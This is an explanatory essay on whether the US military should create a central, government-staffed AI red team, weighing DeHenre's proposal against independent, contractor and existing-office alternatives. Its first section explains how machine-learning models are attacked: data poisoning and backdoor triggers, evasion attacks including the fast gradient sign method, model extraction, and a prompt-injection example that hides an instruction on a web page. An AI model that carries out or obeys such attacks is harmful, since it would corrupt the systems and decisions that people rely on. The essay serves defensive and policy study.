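# Should armed forces build their own AI red teams? The case for and against a central, government-staffed unit

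## How machine learning is attacked and what a red team does

An AI red team attacks its own organisation's artificial intelligence systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before an enemy does. Armed forces are interested in such teams because they now use machine learning (software that derives its rules from examples instead of having programmers write them) for tasks an opponent would want to disrupt, such as spotting vehicles in aerial images or watching networks for intruders. These teams draw on adversarial machine learning, the study and practice of deliberately making machine-learning systems fail and of defending them. Most of the public evidence about the field's military side and most of the argument about who should do the attacking come from the United States.

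### From an input to a decision

A model receives a photograph as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The simplest kind of model, a linear classifier, has a number called a weight for each input. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products to get a score, and compares the score with a threshold. A score above zero might mean "vehicle" and a score below zero "no vehicle". A deep neural network passes the numbers through many layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step between layers. It also produces scores, and it chooses the label with the highest one.

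A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. Developers give the model examples whose correct answers, or labels, they already know. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the model's answers are, and the program adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss. The developers then test the model on examples they have held back, and deploy it if it makes few enough errors.

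This procedure does not force the model to rely on the features a person would use, so the model learns whatever patterns happen to separate the training examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compared the result to a Potemkin village because it is convincing on ordinary data but is exposed as a façade when tested on inputs that seldom occur in ordinary data.

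### Attacks by stage

An enemy can attack a machine learning model before or after it is finished. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks first by when they happen, and then by what the attacker wants, controls and knows.

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts some of the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. Crude versions lower the model's overall accuracy, which developers usually notice in their ordinary accuracy figures. A backdoor is harder to detect because the model works normally unless the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The attacker plants the trigger in some of the training examples so that the model learns to associate it with one label.

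An enemy can poison training data even when an air force uses its own reconnaissance photographs. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies study for the US Air Force, warns that camouflage and deception can do this even where cyber defences are strong. For example, an enemy could spend a year painting a certain mark on the roofs of civilian lorries. Analysts would correctly label the photographs as civilian lorries, and the model would learn to associate the mark with them. If the enemy then painted the mark on missile launchers, the model could mistake them for lorries.

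Models that keep training on live data give attackers more chances. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020), a paper by a US defence and intelligence working group, describes "boiling frog" attacks on software that learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. The intruder shifts the traffic gradually, in steps too small to set off the alarm, until the model accepts malicious activity as normal.

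An evasion attack changes the input to a deployed model, such as an image, a signal or an object's appearance, without changing the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues describe cases in which researchers misled a sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs, and printed spectacle frames that made a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. The military equivalent is a paint scheme that prevents a drone's detector from recognizing a tank that a soldier would still recognize.

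Model theft, usually called "model extraction" in technical papers, is often a step towards another attack. The attacker sends the model many inputs, records the answers and trains a substitute that performs about as well. Researchers have also recovered simple networks from the electromagnetic emissions of the hardware. An army that picked up a crashed enemy drone with a working computer could take its time trying both methods, then design camouflage to fool the copy. The copy need not be exact, since an attack built on one model often works on another, a property called transferability.

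Prompt injection is an attack on language models, the systems that answer questions and draft text. Such a model receives its designer's instructions and any outside material as one stream of text, so anyone who can add words to the outside material can insert instructions of their own. If an intelligence section uses a language model to summarise foreign web pages, an enemy could hide a line on one of them telling the model to leave a certain brigade out of the summary.

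### The arithmetic of an evasion attack

Researchers can define evasion more precisely than any other attack, and they can explain mathematically why a change to an input that is too small to see can have such a large effect.

Write x for the input, y for its correct label, θ for the model's weights and J(θ, x, y) for the loss, which is large when the model's answer is badly wrong. The attacker looks for a change η that makes J(θ, x + η, y) as large as possible, under the rule that no single entry of η may exceed a small size ε. Finding the best η exactly is hard. Goodfellow and colleagues took a shortcut, treating the loss as a straight-line function of the input close to x. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the loss rises as each input number goes up. If the loss is roughly a straight line, the attacker does best by pushing every input by the full ε, upwards where its gradient entry is positive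 and downwards where it is negative:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

This technique, called the fast gradient sign method, needs only one pass of the calculation that developers repeat throughout training, so it takes very little computing power.

The best-known demonstration used GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on a large collection of labelled photographs. The team altered a photograph of a panda, setting ε, the size of the change to each pixel, to 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The network then labelled the panda a gibbon, although its code and weights had not changed. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a survey, reprints the picture and reports the result in its caption.

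Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 inputs, one for each pixel of a 100-by-100 black-and-white image. Each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a score above zero means "vehicle". An image scores +0.8, and an attacker may change each input by 0.01. Lowering an input with a positive weight, or raising one with a negative weight, reduces the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But changing all 10,000 inputs this way reduces it by 1.0, to −0.2, so the classifier no longer labels the image a vehicle.

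If the direction of each change is random, as it might be with rain or sensor noise, most of the changes cancel out. The typical movement in the score grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, so it comes to 100 × 0.0001, or 0.01. Noise would need eighty times its typical effect to flip the decision. A model can therefore withstand bad weather and still fail against an opponent who changes each pixel by no more than the weather did. In general, an aimed attack moves the score by ε × m × n, where ε is the size of the change to each input, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs, so an attacker can move the score further when inputs are large and detailed.

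Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The error rate rose to 99% when they changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the full range from blank paper to ink (ε = 0.25), although people can still read images altered by that much.

It is less certain that the same account explains deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the straight-line assumption and found that an original image and its attacked version did not lie in the same linear region of the network. The network's behaviour was also less linear along the attack's direction than along random ones. The method still works on deep networks, but the example above is exact for linear models and gives only an intuition for other models.

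This form of the attack assumes that the attacker can read the model's gradient and edit each pixel. An enemy in the field may be able to do neither. An attacker who can only submit inputs and see the answers can still find a successful change, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries in recent work that Vassilev and colleagues cite, or can build the attack on a copy of the model and rely on it transferring to the original. Being unable to edit pixels is a harder constraint. Paint has to keep working from different distances and angles and in different light, so attackers optimise the pattern over many simulated views at once.

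### What makes a team a red team

The usual American definition, in NIST's glossary entry for *red team*, describes people who are organised, and have permission, to emulate how a possible enemy would attack an organisation's security. NIST says the purpose is to improve that security by demonstrating what successful attacks do and what works for the defenders in an operational environment. Emulation is the demanding part, because the team has to work out what a particular opponent wants, what it can reach and what it would consider worth doing.

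The term "red teaming" has become looser when applied to AI. Vassilev and colleagues define red teaming of an AI system as a structured effort, often adversarial, to find flaws of any kind, including unwanted behaviour that no enemy provoked. The useful sense for armed forces is narrower. An AI red team in this sense is a group authorised to attack its own side's AI systems as an enemy would, to find and report weaknesses.

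People often confuse red teaming with penetration testing, which is narrower. In one of the definitions under NIST's *penetration testing* entry, assessors working under specific constraints try to defeat a system's security features. Those constraints include time, resources and skills, according to the NIST control text reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*. Red team exercises, according to the companion text that ATO Pathways reproduces, simulate attempts to compromise the organisation's missions, by deceiving its staff as well as by technical means. A penetration tester may well be finished after getting into the server that holds a targeting model, whereas a red team would go on to examine what an enemy could then do to the targeting.

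Developers ordinarily test a model's performance by running it on held-back examples and counting its mistakes, without simulating an attacker. A model with a backdoor can get a perfect score because those examples don't contain the trigger, and the National Academies committee judged it intractable to test for every possible trigger.

Operational testing tries out a complete system with its real users, in realistic conditions, against a realistic enemy. Under a Defense Department directive of January 2023, the department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has to judge whether the autonomous weapons the office oversees have met testing standards in such conditions, "including potential adversary action". This work overlaps with red-teaming, but operational testers want to know whether a unit can carry out its mission with the system, while a red team looks for ways an enemy could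 prevent that. Testers can then check the system against threats the red team has uncovered, which is why the committee wanted the two kinds of work kept very close.

In a classic exercise, a red team attacks and a blue team must defend over a significant period and in a representative setting, according to NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* entry. In a purple team, the attackers and defenders work together. The attackers run one technique, the defenders look at what their monitors picked up, and both sides adjust and repeat. This tends to produce fixes quickly, but it doesn't test whether the defenders would have noticed the attack unprompted.

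### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose an army wants to know whether an enemy could hide vehicles from the detector on its reconnaissance drone. An assessment would go roughly as follows.

1. Scope. The red team and the program office (the office that buys and manages the drone) agree on what the team may attack. It could be the detector alone, or also the training data, the data link and the analyst who reads the alerts. They settle dates, places and who can call a halt.

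2. Threat model. The team writes down who the enemy is, what it wants and what it can do. Realism matters more here than elegance. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that had left a commercial phishing detector unsure. They found 100 adversarial examples among them, and the criminals had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no gradients involved.

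3. Access. With the model's weights in hand the team works fast and sees the worst case. With nothing but a view of the drone from below, it sees something closer to the enemy's position. The National Academies committee found that attacks needing unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems with ordinary protections, though it added that transferability may let some of them through anyway. A finding means little unless the team records which kind of access it had.

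4. Attack. The team develops a pattern in software, against recorded footage. Then it paints the pattern on a real vehicle and flies the drone over it, at several heights and hours of the day.

5. Measurement of mission effect. A wrong label on one video frame may change nothing if the system tracks the vehicle across the gap, or if the analyst spots it. The cost of an error also depends on the job. A surveillance mission suffers most from missed vehicles, a strike mission from false ones. Most published research stops short of this step. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), which announced the SABER programme for red-teaming battlefield AI, the Pentagon's research agency observed that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with full control of the data.

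6. Report. The program office learns what failed, how often, under which conditions and with what access, in enough detail for its engineers to reproduce the failure.

7. Fix. Hardening means changing a model, or the system around it, so that known attacks succeed less often. The best-known method, adversarial training, adds attacked examples with their correct labels to the training data. It cut one network's error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9% in the experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, whereas training on random noise of the same size left the rate between 86% and 91%. Adversarial training takes more computing and usually costs some accuracy on clean data. Other fixes lie outside the model, such as tighter control of who can query it, or a monitor that flags implausible output.

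8. Retest. Trying the old paint pattern again proves only that the fix stops the old paint pattern. The team has to attack afresh, with knowledge of the defence. Researchers who did this to 13 published defences got around every one of them, and Vassilev and colleagues treat such adaptive attacks as the proper standard for any new one.

AI red teaming requires people who can compute a gradient and people who know how a drone crew behaves under pressure. The team also needs enough standing to get a program office to pay for repairs. In 2021, Rena DeHenre, a US Air Force intelligence officer, proposed that the Defense Department lead, task and staff a single central team. An independent body, contractors or existing testing offices could do the work instead.

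## The case for a central team staffed by the military

DeHenre made her proposal in September 2021, in a short article for the online journal *Over the Horizon*. She had just finished a research fellowship at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where she studied adversarial machine learning and what it means for cyber operations. The article is a call to get started and does not discuss headcount, budget or who the team would report to.

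### What DeHenre asked for

The team's main task would be to assess the department's algorithms, demonstrate their weaknesses and recommend ways to make them more robust. DeHenre expected it to take on other functions as it matured, though she did not name any. If the team could only make recommendations, a program office could ignore them and field the system unchanged. DeHenre also wanted the team to "create and execute DoD authorities". In military usage, an authority is permission to do something, such as attack a live network. The authorities she had in mind might include the power to demand repairs, but she did not say.

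The team would also be the department's single point of contact on adversarial machine learning for research laboratories, foreign partners, other federal agencies and universities. A university researcher who found a new way to fool vehicle detectors could report it to the team, which would also take questions from allied air forces concerned about such attacks. DeHenre thought this would give the department "a seat at the table" in a field where outsiders were making most of the discoveries.

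DeHenre admitted that the department was short of people who could do the work. At first the team would rely heavily on researchers and industry partners, and the department might have to hire machine-learning specialists on contract. Operators, meaning service members who know the missions, would work beside these specialists. She believed the operators would quickly pick up the technical skills during an assignment to the team. Until then they would be useful because they could tell what an attack would do to an operation.

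She imagined that officers would eventually compete for places, as they do for the Air Force Weapons School, which turns experienced aircrew and other specialists into expert instructors. She also compared the team to the Junior Officer Cryptologic Career Program, which moves selected junior officers through a series of signals-intelligence jobs. Weapons School graduates go on to teach other units, so the first comparison suggests that the team would spread knowledge through the forces as well as test systems, but would also keep losing people soon after training them.

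DeHenre was firmest about control. She wrote that the team had to be "DoD lead, DoD tasked, DoD staffed" because the department should not outsource some parts of warfare. Defense One's *Vulnerabilities May Slow Air Force’s Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* paraphrased this as requiring the team to come "from military ranks", which is stronger than what she wrote. The department also employs civilian scientists and engineers, so a team made up partly of them would meet her condition. Her early reliance on contractors is harder to reconcile with that condition. She probably meant that the department would lead and task the team from the first day and staff it fully later.

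### A general takes up the idea

Later that month Lt. Gen. Mary O'Brien, who was in charge of Air Force intelligence and cyber policy, brought up the article at the Air Force Association's annual conference. She recalled that DeHenre had come back from her fellowship and asked which organisation she could join to help defend the service's algorithms. According to Defense One, O'Brien told her, "Rena, that organization doesn't exist in the Air Force. You're it!"

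O'Brien's own concern was complacency. She said people assumed that once the Air Force had an algorithm and its training data, both were safe. An enemy who introduced uncertainty at any point in the process would leave the service "dead in the water", according to FedScoop's *As Air Force adopts AI, it must also defend it* (2021). She called DeHenre a "maverick", and Air & Space Forces Magazine added that DeHenre was the kind of maverick O'Brien said she had been encouraged to "protect and promote".

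This is good evidence that there was a gap. The Air Force's most senior intelligence officer had no obvious reason to invent one, and she admitted it to an audience that included much of her own service. But she was speaking about the Air Force, and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the department's central AI office, had its own red team in 2021. O'Brien also supported the officer and acknowledged the problem more clearly than she endorsed the design. None of the three accounts reports her promising staff or money, or arguing that the team should be central or staffed by government employees. The officer who was "it" was by then a student at the School of Advanced Air and Space Studies, where, O'Brien said, she was continuing to work on the subject.

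### What the national commission recommended

DeHenre's main authority is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), whose 15 commissioners delivered their final report to Congress and the executive branch on 1 March 2021. She cites its findings that the department needs a major shift in its culture and in how it buys technology, that it must be "AI ready" by 2025 but lacks the workforce, and that adversarial machine learning is a real threat and decision makers give it too little priority.

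NSCAI's *Foundations of Future Defense* says the Defense Department "lags far behind the commercial sector" in adopting technologies such as AI, and calls for a digitally literate workforce and modern business practices by 2025. The phrase "AI-ready" comes from the commission's leaders, Eric Schmidt and Robert Work, quoted in GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report*. The chapter summaries in NSCAI's *The Final Report* warn that without digital experts the government will remain unprepared to buy, build or use AI.

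However, DeHenre's first two findings are about whether the department can adopt AI at all, so they would support hiring more programmers as well as they support founding a red team. The shortage of talent even counts against her argument, since a department that cannot find enough people to build AI will struggle to find people to attack it.

Her third finding does bear on red-teaming, and the commission gave evidence for it. NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* says that engineers have, with rare exceptions, treated the protection of AI systems as an afterthought. It cites a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, and an estimate that less than 1% of AI research funding went to security. It also calls the threat "not hypothetical", although the attacks it cites were on commercial systems.

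DeHenre leaves out the passage that would have helped her case most. In the same chapter, the commission recommended creating dedicated red teams to attack AI systems and try to break them. It said that because so few people had the expertise, the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, should consider setting up "government-wide communities of AI red-teaming capabilities" to serve many AI projects.

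This resembles DeHenre's central unit, but a community is looser and could be a network of specialists who stay in their own offices and help each other. The fullest account of what the commission had in mind is *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), a stand-alone version of an appendix to the final report. Eric Horvitz was one of the commissioners and chaired its work on ethics and responsible AI. In this account, the shared communities might sit "at a DoD service or IC element level, or higher", where IC stands for the intelligence community. Separate teams in the Air Force, the Navy and an intelligence agency would all fit that description, whereas DeHenre wanted one team for the whole department.

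Horvitz and colleagues also gave red teams a wider job than DeHenre did, which included looking for unintentional failures as well as deliberate attacks. This means running a system through the full range of realistic conditions even when no enemy is involved, so such a team would spend part of its time on ordinary testing.

An earlier proposal is a closer match for DeHenre's idea. In October 2020 Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, published *Building Trust Through Testing* with Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz at the consultancy WestExec Advisors. In a passage that NSCAI quotes in a footnote, they called for a national AI red team as a central hub. It would bring together military operators and analysts, AI researchers, testers and intelligence staff to imitate realistic enemy attacks in a simulated operational environment. They described this team as independent. DeHenre's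 distinctive contribution was to insist that the Defense Department lead, task and staff such a team.

### The argument in six premises

DeHenre does not set out her reasoning step by step, but it can be put this way:

1. An enemy can make military machine-learning models fail.
2. Capable enemies will try.
3. The department's existing testers do not cover such attacks.
4. Few people have the expertise, so the department should pool them.
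5. Judging how much harm an attack would do takes knowledge of the mission.
6. The department must not outsource some of this work.

Therefore the department should create one standing AI red team and lead, task and staff it itself.

The first three premises, if true, show that somebody should be attacking the department's AI, but not who. The scarcity of experts favours one team over twenty, the need for mission knowledge is a reason to put operators on that team, and the objection to outsourcing is a reason to keep it inside government. Someone could therefore accept everything DeHenre says about the threat and still think she has chosen the wrong organisation to deal with it.

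She gives the most evidence for the claim that models can fail under attack. She uses the panda example and cites *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, a paper by Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio, to show more broadly that many models are vulnerable to small changes in their inputs. These are laboratory results on civilian image classifiers. She offers no example of a military model failing, but it is reasonable to infer that military models could fail too, because they learn in the same way. She also wrongly says that the panda attack takes a few bits of code inserted into the original algorithm. The attackers changed only the picture, so in that respect the attack is easier than she suggests.

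DeHenre relies on the commission's word for the claim that enemies will try, and names no country, unit or incident. Others at the time made the same prediction with little more evidence. Horvitz and colleagues judged that national security systems were "likely targets of sustained adversarial efforts". Flournoy said, "The adversary gets a vote", at an October 2020 event hosted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and she expected enemies to poison data and cause systems to malfunction. They are probably right, since armed forces have long tried to deceive each other's sensors. But a commander can't work out from this prediction how much of the budget to spend on the threat.

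DeHenre does not mention the department's existing testers, so a reader has to infer from her proposal that nobody was doing the work. O'Brien's remark partly fills that gap, as does Flournoy's comment at the same event that the department's testing establishment was not well suited to AI. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* likewise found that traditional testing could not provide enough assurance and called for "an entirely new type". Yet it mostly recommended better testing, through new policies, more widely available tools and updated test ranges. It also proposed a standing group of experts, including some who knew adversarial techniques, to advise agencies from the National AI Initiative Office. That group would sit outside the Defense Department and would not carry out attacks. Weaknesses in existing testing are therefore as much a reason to improve that testing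 as to create a new unit.

The premise about scarcity has better support, because the commission explicitly argued that scarce expertise was a reason to share teams. A hypothetical example shows the appeal of pooling. Suppose twelve program offices each need one assessment a year, and each assessment takes four specialists two months. If every office hires its own team, the department needs 48 specialists, who will do assessments for only two months of the year. The twelve assessments would take one team 24 months, so a central unit could finish them in a year with two teams, or eight people. If each system also needs a month of retesting after repairs, the unit needs a third team, or twelve people in total.

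The saving shrinks if the systems reach their deadlines at the same time, because most of the offices will have to wait. It also shrinks if the systems have so little in common that the specialists must spend weeks learning how each one works before they can assess it. The saving does not depend on who employs the specialists, since a company or a university laboratory could serve twelve program offices just as a government unit could.

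DeHenre devotes one sentence to mission knowledge, claiming that operators would understand the operational impact of an attack. The claim is unsupported but, in its modest form, hard to dispute. A specialist can measure how often a painted vehicle escapes a detector, but only someone who has worked with a drone crew can say whether the crew would have noticed the vehicle anyway. The claim does not establish that operators must belong to the team permanently, since a team of specialists could borrow a drone pilot for a month.

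DeHenre's conclusion depends most on her last premise, which she supports least. She writes that there are parts of warfare the department should not contract out. Few people would disagree, but she doesn't explain why attacking one's own software in a test is one of them. Companies build the department's aircraft and write much of its code, and she would let contractors do much of the technical work in the early years. American law restricts what agencies may outsource, but she doesn't appeal to it. To support the premise, she would need to say which decisions or activities in red-teaming belong to the government and why.

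### Reasons its supporters could add

The case is stronger than DeHenre's five-minute article makes it. The article does not mention that a standing team would retain what it learned from earlier tests. Attacks often transfer between models, so a pattern that hides a lorry from an Army detector may also work against an Air Force detector, particularly if both programs started from the same publicly available network. Two program offices working separately could each take months to discover this, whereas a team that had tested the first system would try the pattern on the second in the first week of testing. Horvitz and colleagues recommended that organisations keep an accurate inventory of third-party components and a plan for responding to new vulnerabilities. A central team would be well placed to keep such an inventory for the whole department.

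A central team's memory of past flaws would also stay useful longer than it would in ordinary computer security. According to a Georgetown University research paper quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, engineers often cannot patch machine-learning vulnerabilities as they would traditional software. If a weakness persists in one system for years, other offices have more time to repeat the mistake and more to gain from hearing about it.

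Supporters also argue that a military team would have better access to secret information. To imitate a particular enemy, a red team needs to know what that enemy's sensors, jammers and hackers can do, and much of that knowledge is classified. It may also need the model's weights, the training data and details of how a unit uses the system in combat. Outside researchers usually have none of this and would have to attack a stand-in. Flournoy and her co-authors wanted technical and intelligence expertise in the same organisation so that the attacks would be realistic.

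But contractors can hold security clearances too. The need for secrecy is a reason to use a cleared team with good access, but that team need not be employed by the government. Centralising the work also creates a risk that DeHenre does not mention. A single unit would hold a record of how to defeat a large share of the department's AI, and an enemy who stole it would need to do little red-teaming of its own. The unit could keep its findings in separate compartments, but the more it did so, the less its members could apply lessons from one system to another.

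Supporters could also argue that companies have a conflict of interest when they test their own models. A company may lose a sale if the test goes badly, and it usually chooses the test. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, urges the department to replace vendor-led evaluations with its own testing and to permit red-teaming before deployment. A government team has no product to sell, and it does not have to worry, as a hired red team might, about losing its next contract over a harsh report.

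A red team with no stake in selling a system can still be influenced by the buyer's interests. The officer who runs a program office wants to deliver a working system on time, so he has reason to hope for a mild report, and a red team inside his office would be under direct pressure to write one. This is a good argument for DeHenre's central unit over a small team in each program, provided that the unit reports to someone who isn't responsible for delivering the systems it attacks. Her article doesn't identify that person. If the unit reported to a senior official whose main goal was to field AI quickly, it could face the same pressure.

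## The alternatives: an independent body, contractors, or testing inside existing offices

Any red team inside the Defense Department would report to someone there, and most of the department's leaders want AI in the field soon. Mikel Rodriguez, who oversaw decision-science research at MITRE, a non-profit that does technical work for the US government, would avoid this problem by keeping the team outside every agency and company. Others would hire companies to red-team the systems, or leave the work to the offices that already buy and test weapons.

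### A team outside every agency and company

In MITRE's *Creating an AI Red Team to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, Rodriguez argued for an independent AI red team that would work across government, universities and industry. He was writing about energy, transport and hospitals, but his main reason applies to armed forces too. Companies and universities make the biggest advances in AI and spend far more on research than governments do, and nearly all AI relies on proprietary algorithms. A team inside one agency would therefore see only a small part of what it needed to understand.

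He set four requirements. The team must be independent, and it must keep sensitive data secure while being open about the risks it finds. It must know what real attackers know, so it has to collect and keep all the information it can on existing AI systems and ways to attack them. It must maintain a threat model that estimates how likely each weakness is and how much an attack would harm the model and the infrastructure that depends on it. And it must base its advice on measurements. Much of the evidence about AI attacks uses academic metrics that may mean little in operations, so the team would have to invent better ones.

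Suppose a company sells the same vision model to a car maker, a port and the Navy, and the car maker's testers discover that a certain pattern of stickers blinds it. They have no particular reason to tell the Navy. If a Navy team found the flaw first, it might classify the finding. An independent team could test the model once and warn all three customers. The company might also be more willing to show its code to a body that isn't one of its biggest customers.

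According to ExecutiveGov's *MITRE Report Offers Recommendations to Advance AI Red Teaming*, MITRE asked the incoming administration in 2024 to require that independent parties red-team high-risk AI systems before executive-branch agencies, including the Defense Department, acquire them. MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (2024) also recommends publishing red-team reports where appropriate and creating a National AI Center of Excellence, where government and companies could work together on threats. The testing requirement differs from Rodriguez's single team because any number of independent testers could satisfy it.

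MITRE has an interest in the outcome, because the team Rodriguez describes looks very much like MITRE. It runs federally funded research centres, and when he made his proposal it was developing tools to assess weaknesses in AI supply chains. He may still be right, but MITRE's position shows a weakness in his argument, because a body can be outside every agency and still depend on agencies for its income. If the Pentagon pays for the tests, the testers may worry about next year's funding much as a company worries about its next contract.

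Someone who preferred DeHenre's unit would challenge the call for measurements most strongly. To measure what an attack does to an air-defence battery, the team needs the battery, its crew and secret information about how they fight. The department could give outsiders security clearances and access, but it would then decide what they saw, and they would lose much of the independence that was the reason for using outsiders.

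Openness is also harder in military work. Publishing a flaw in a hospital's software lets other hospitals fix theirs, but publishing a flaw in a missile's target-recognition model mainly helps the enemy. MITRE's phrase "where appropriate" allows for this, but armed forces could use it to keep nearly every military report secret. An independent body makes most sense for commercial models that civilians also use, including the language models armed forces now buy, and least sense for software used only in weapons.

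### Contractors and automated attacks

DeHenre expected to rely on contractors at first because the department was short of specialists. If companies have the talent, the department could keep hiring them. Some vendors would go further and automate much of the work.

Elad Schulman, chief executive of the security company Lasso Security, argued in *The next innovation in AI for defense* (2025) that traditional red-teaming is too slow for language models. His company could profit if the Pentagon took his advice. He pointed out that an ordinary program follows rules its developers wrote, whereas the behaviour of a language-model application depends on prompts that keep changing. The Army and the Air Force are adopting these applications too fast for their security teams to keep up, and people with AI skills are scarce.

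His solution is "autonomous purple teaming", in which AI agents play both attackers and defenders. They attack the application continuously and adjust its defences when an attack gets through, by enforcing a policy automatically or by acting on an administrator's instructions. He says this would cut repair time from days to minutes.

Schulman gives no figures for the workload, but a rough calculation supports his worry. Suppose the department has 200 language-model applications and each one changes every month, making 2,400 versions a year. If a full assessment takes four specialists two months, one team can do six a year. Covering every version would take 400 teams, or 1,600 specialists. No armed force will hire that many, but software could run thousands of stored attacks against each new version overnight.

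Among sources with no product to sell, the National Academies offer the best support for using outside talent in their account of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video with machine learning. According to their report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), Maven's first staff had no experience testing AI. They relied heavily on the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Army and Air Force research laboratories, and several companies that had fielded AI models. They also borrowed methods from industry and universities because the Pentagon had no handbook of its own.

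But in addition to each company's own test results, the Maven team insisted on further tests, which the department led using data it had withheld from the companies. Maven is therefore evidence that outsiders can supply the skill while a government office with little experience keeps control of the testing. It is weaker evidence about red-teaming, since these tests mostly measured how well the models performed. The National Academies committee also had a tie to the industry. One of its two chairs worked for the chip company Nvidia, as Blatt (2023) noted in *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development*.

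Experience with Maven also weakens the numerical argument for automation. The amount of testing each new version needed depended on how much had changed, and later versions usually needed less than the first few. A human team could therefore examine major changes closely and leave routine checks to software.

Automation has a more serious problem with repairs. Hardening often reduces accuracy somewhat, as the National Academies committee also found, and an automatic repair could do this without anyone noticing. For example, an agent might tighten a filter to stop a prompt injection and also block genuine field reports that use similar words. The analyst who depends on those reports would see fewer of them without knowing why. If the repair takes only minutes, there is little chance to catch the mistake before it matters, because a person still has to check the change against the mission and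 cannot do that in minutes.

There is also a conflict of interest, because under Schulman's plan a single company could supply the attacker, the defender and the score. An army could reduce the problem by buying attack software from one company and defences from another, then keeping some attacks secret from both. Even then, the software would test language-model applications, the only systems for which Schulman claims his method works. It could not carry out physical tests, such as painting a lorry and flying a drone over it.

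### Building on the offices that exist

Service test organisations already have ranges, aircraft and experienced trial staff. Program offices have the engineers and money to fix the problems a trial reveals. Testers who join a project while its engineers are still collecting data may catch a poisoned data set before anyone trains a model on it. A separate team that arrives when the system is nearly finished may have to recommend starting again. The National Academies committee concluded that, compared with traditional testing, AI testing needs "radically deeper continuous technical integration" among designers, testers and users.

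The committee therefore advised the Air Force to work through its program offices to build AI requirements into established weapons programs, and to include AI testing in each weapon's master test plan, wherever that made operational sense. Its recommendations are not a case against new red teams, because it also told the service to establish a red-teaming activity for AI, test systems against the threats the red team uncovered, and direct investment at the red team's findings.

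The National Academies committee went further in the chapter behind these recommendations, where it wrote that the Air Force must establish "dedicated independent AI red teams", though not ones completely separate from the testing establishment. It compared them to "red air", the pilots who play the enemy in training, whom it credited with making the Air Force more effective over 40 years. The red teams would also help develop attacks on enemy AI. The committee and DeHenre agreed that government should control a standing team that thinks like an enemy, but DeHenre wanted one team for the whole department, while the committee, which was advising only the Air and Space Forces, wanted teams inside those services' test organisations.

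The red teams would work under a "champion" for AI testing, a general or senior civilian who would report to the Secretary of the Air Force and have the authority and resources to make changes across the service. The Air Force had named a chief of AI test and operations in 2022, but the committee judged that this officer lacked such authority. As a precedent, it cited a group that the Air Force's chief of staff chartered to lead experimentation under one general, Ellen Pawlikowski. The group was chartered before an earlier National Academies study of experimentation had finished, and it was still active years later.

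The committee also warned test organisations not to let a weapon's schedule hold up tests of the AI it carries. One speaker described a delay in flight testing that held up a planned rapid test of an AI component. The committee suggested doing much of the AI testing before the component goes into the aircraft. That advice supports part of the case for a separate team, which could begin work without waiting for the aircraft.

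In *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (2019), Rand Waltzman and Thomas Szayna of the non-profit research organisation RAND proposed strengthening the computer emergency response teams (CERTs) that deal with cyber-attacks, and FIRST, the international forum that coordinates them. The CERTs would hire people with machine-learning skills, use red-teaming to look for vulnerabilities and accept confidential reports of flaws. Waltzman and Szayna also criticised Project Maven for having no explicit mandate to detect and counter deception, and said every future effort should have one. They did not discuss what program offices or service test organisations should do.

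The existing teams would need new people because an AI system can be made to fail without a security breach, which is usually defined as unauthorised access to a network, device or data. In one experiment, researchers made a vision system mistake a revolver for a mousetrap by rotating the revolver in the scene. Nobody had broken into anything, so a response team trained to look for intruders would have found nothing to investigate.

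Waltzman and Szayna's history of the CERTs gives some support to the case for a new central unit. The first CERT was set up at Carnegie Mellon University after the Morris worm spread across the internet in November 1988. Others copied it, but a year later a second worm showed that the teams could not coordinate, which led to the creation of FIRST in 1990. The organisations that Waltzman and Szayna wanted to build on had therefore begun as new units, and then needed a central body to make them work together. They also quoted a 2019 Navy review which found that the United States was still "too often incapable of defending itself" against cyber-attacks. If existing teams were struggling with familiar threats, machine learning would add to their work.

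The Air Force's test organisations had a similar problem. According to Blatt, the committee found that the service lacked both the capacity and the digital infrastructure to support AI development and testing. The committee proposed moving people with the right skills into the test force and training others, but this takes years and draws on the same small pool of experts that DeHenre wanted to put in one place. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, urged the department to create a common, technically grounded framework across all the services. This could reduce duplication because one office could more easily use another's results, but neither would gain specialists.

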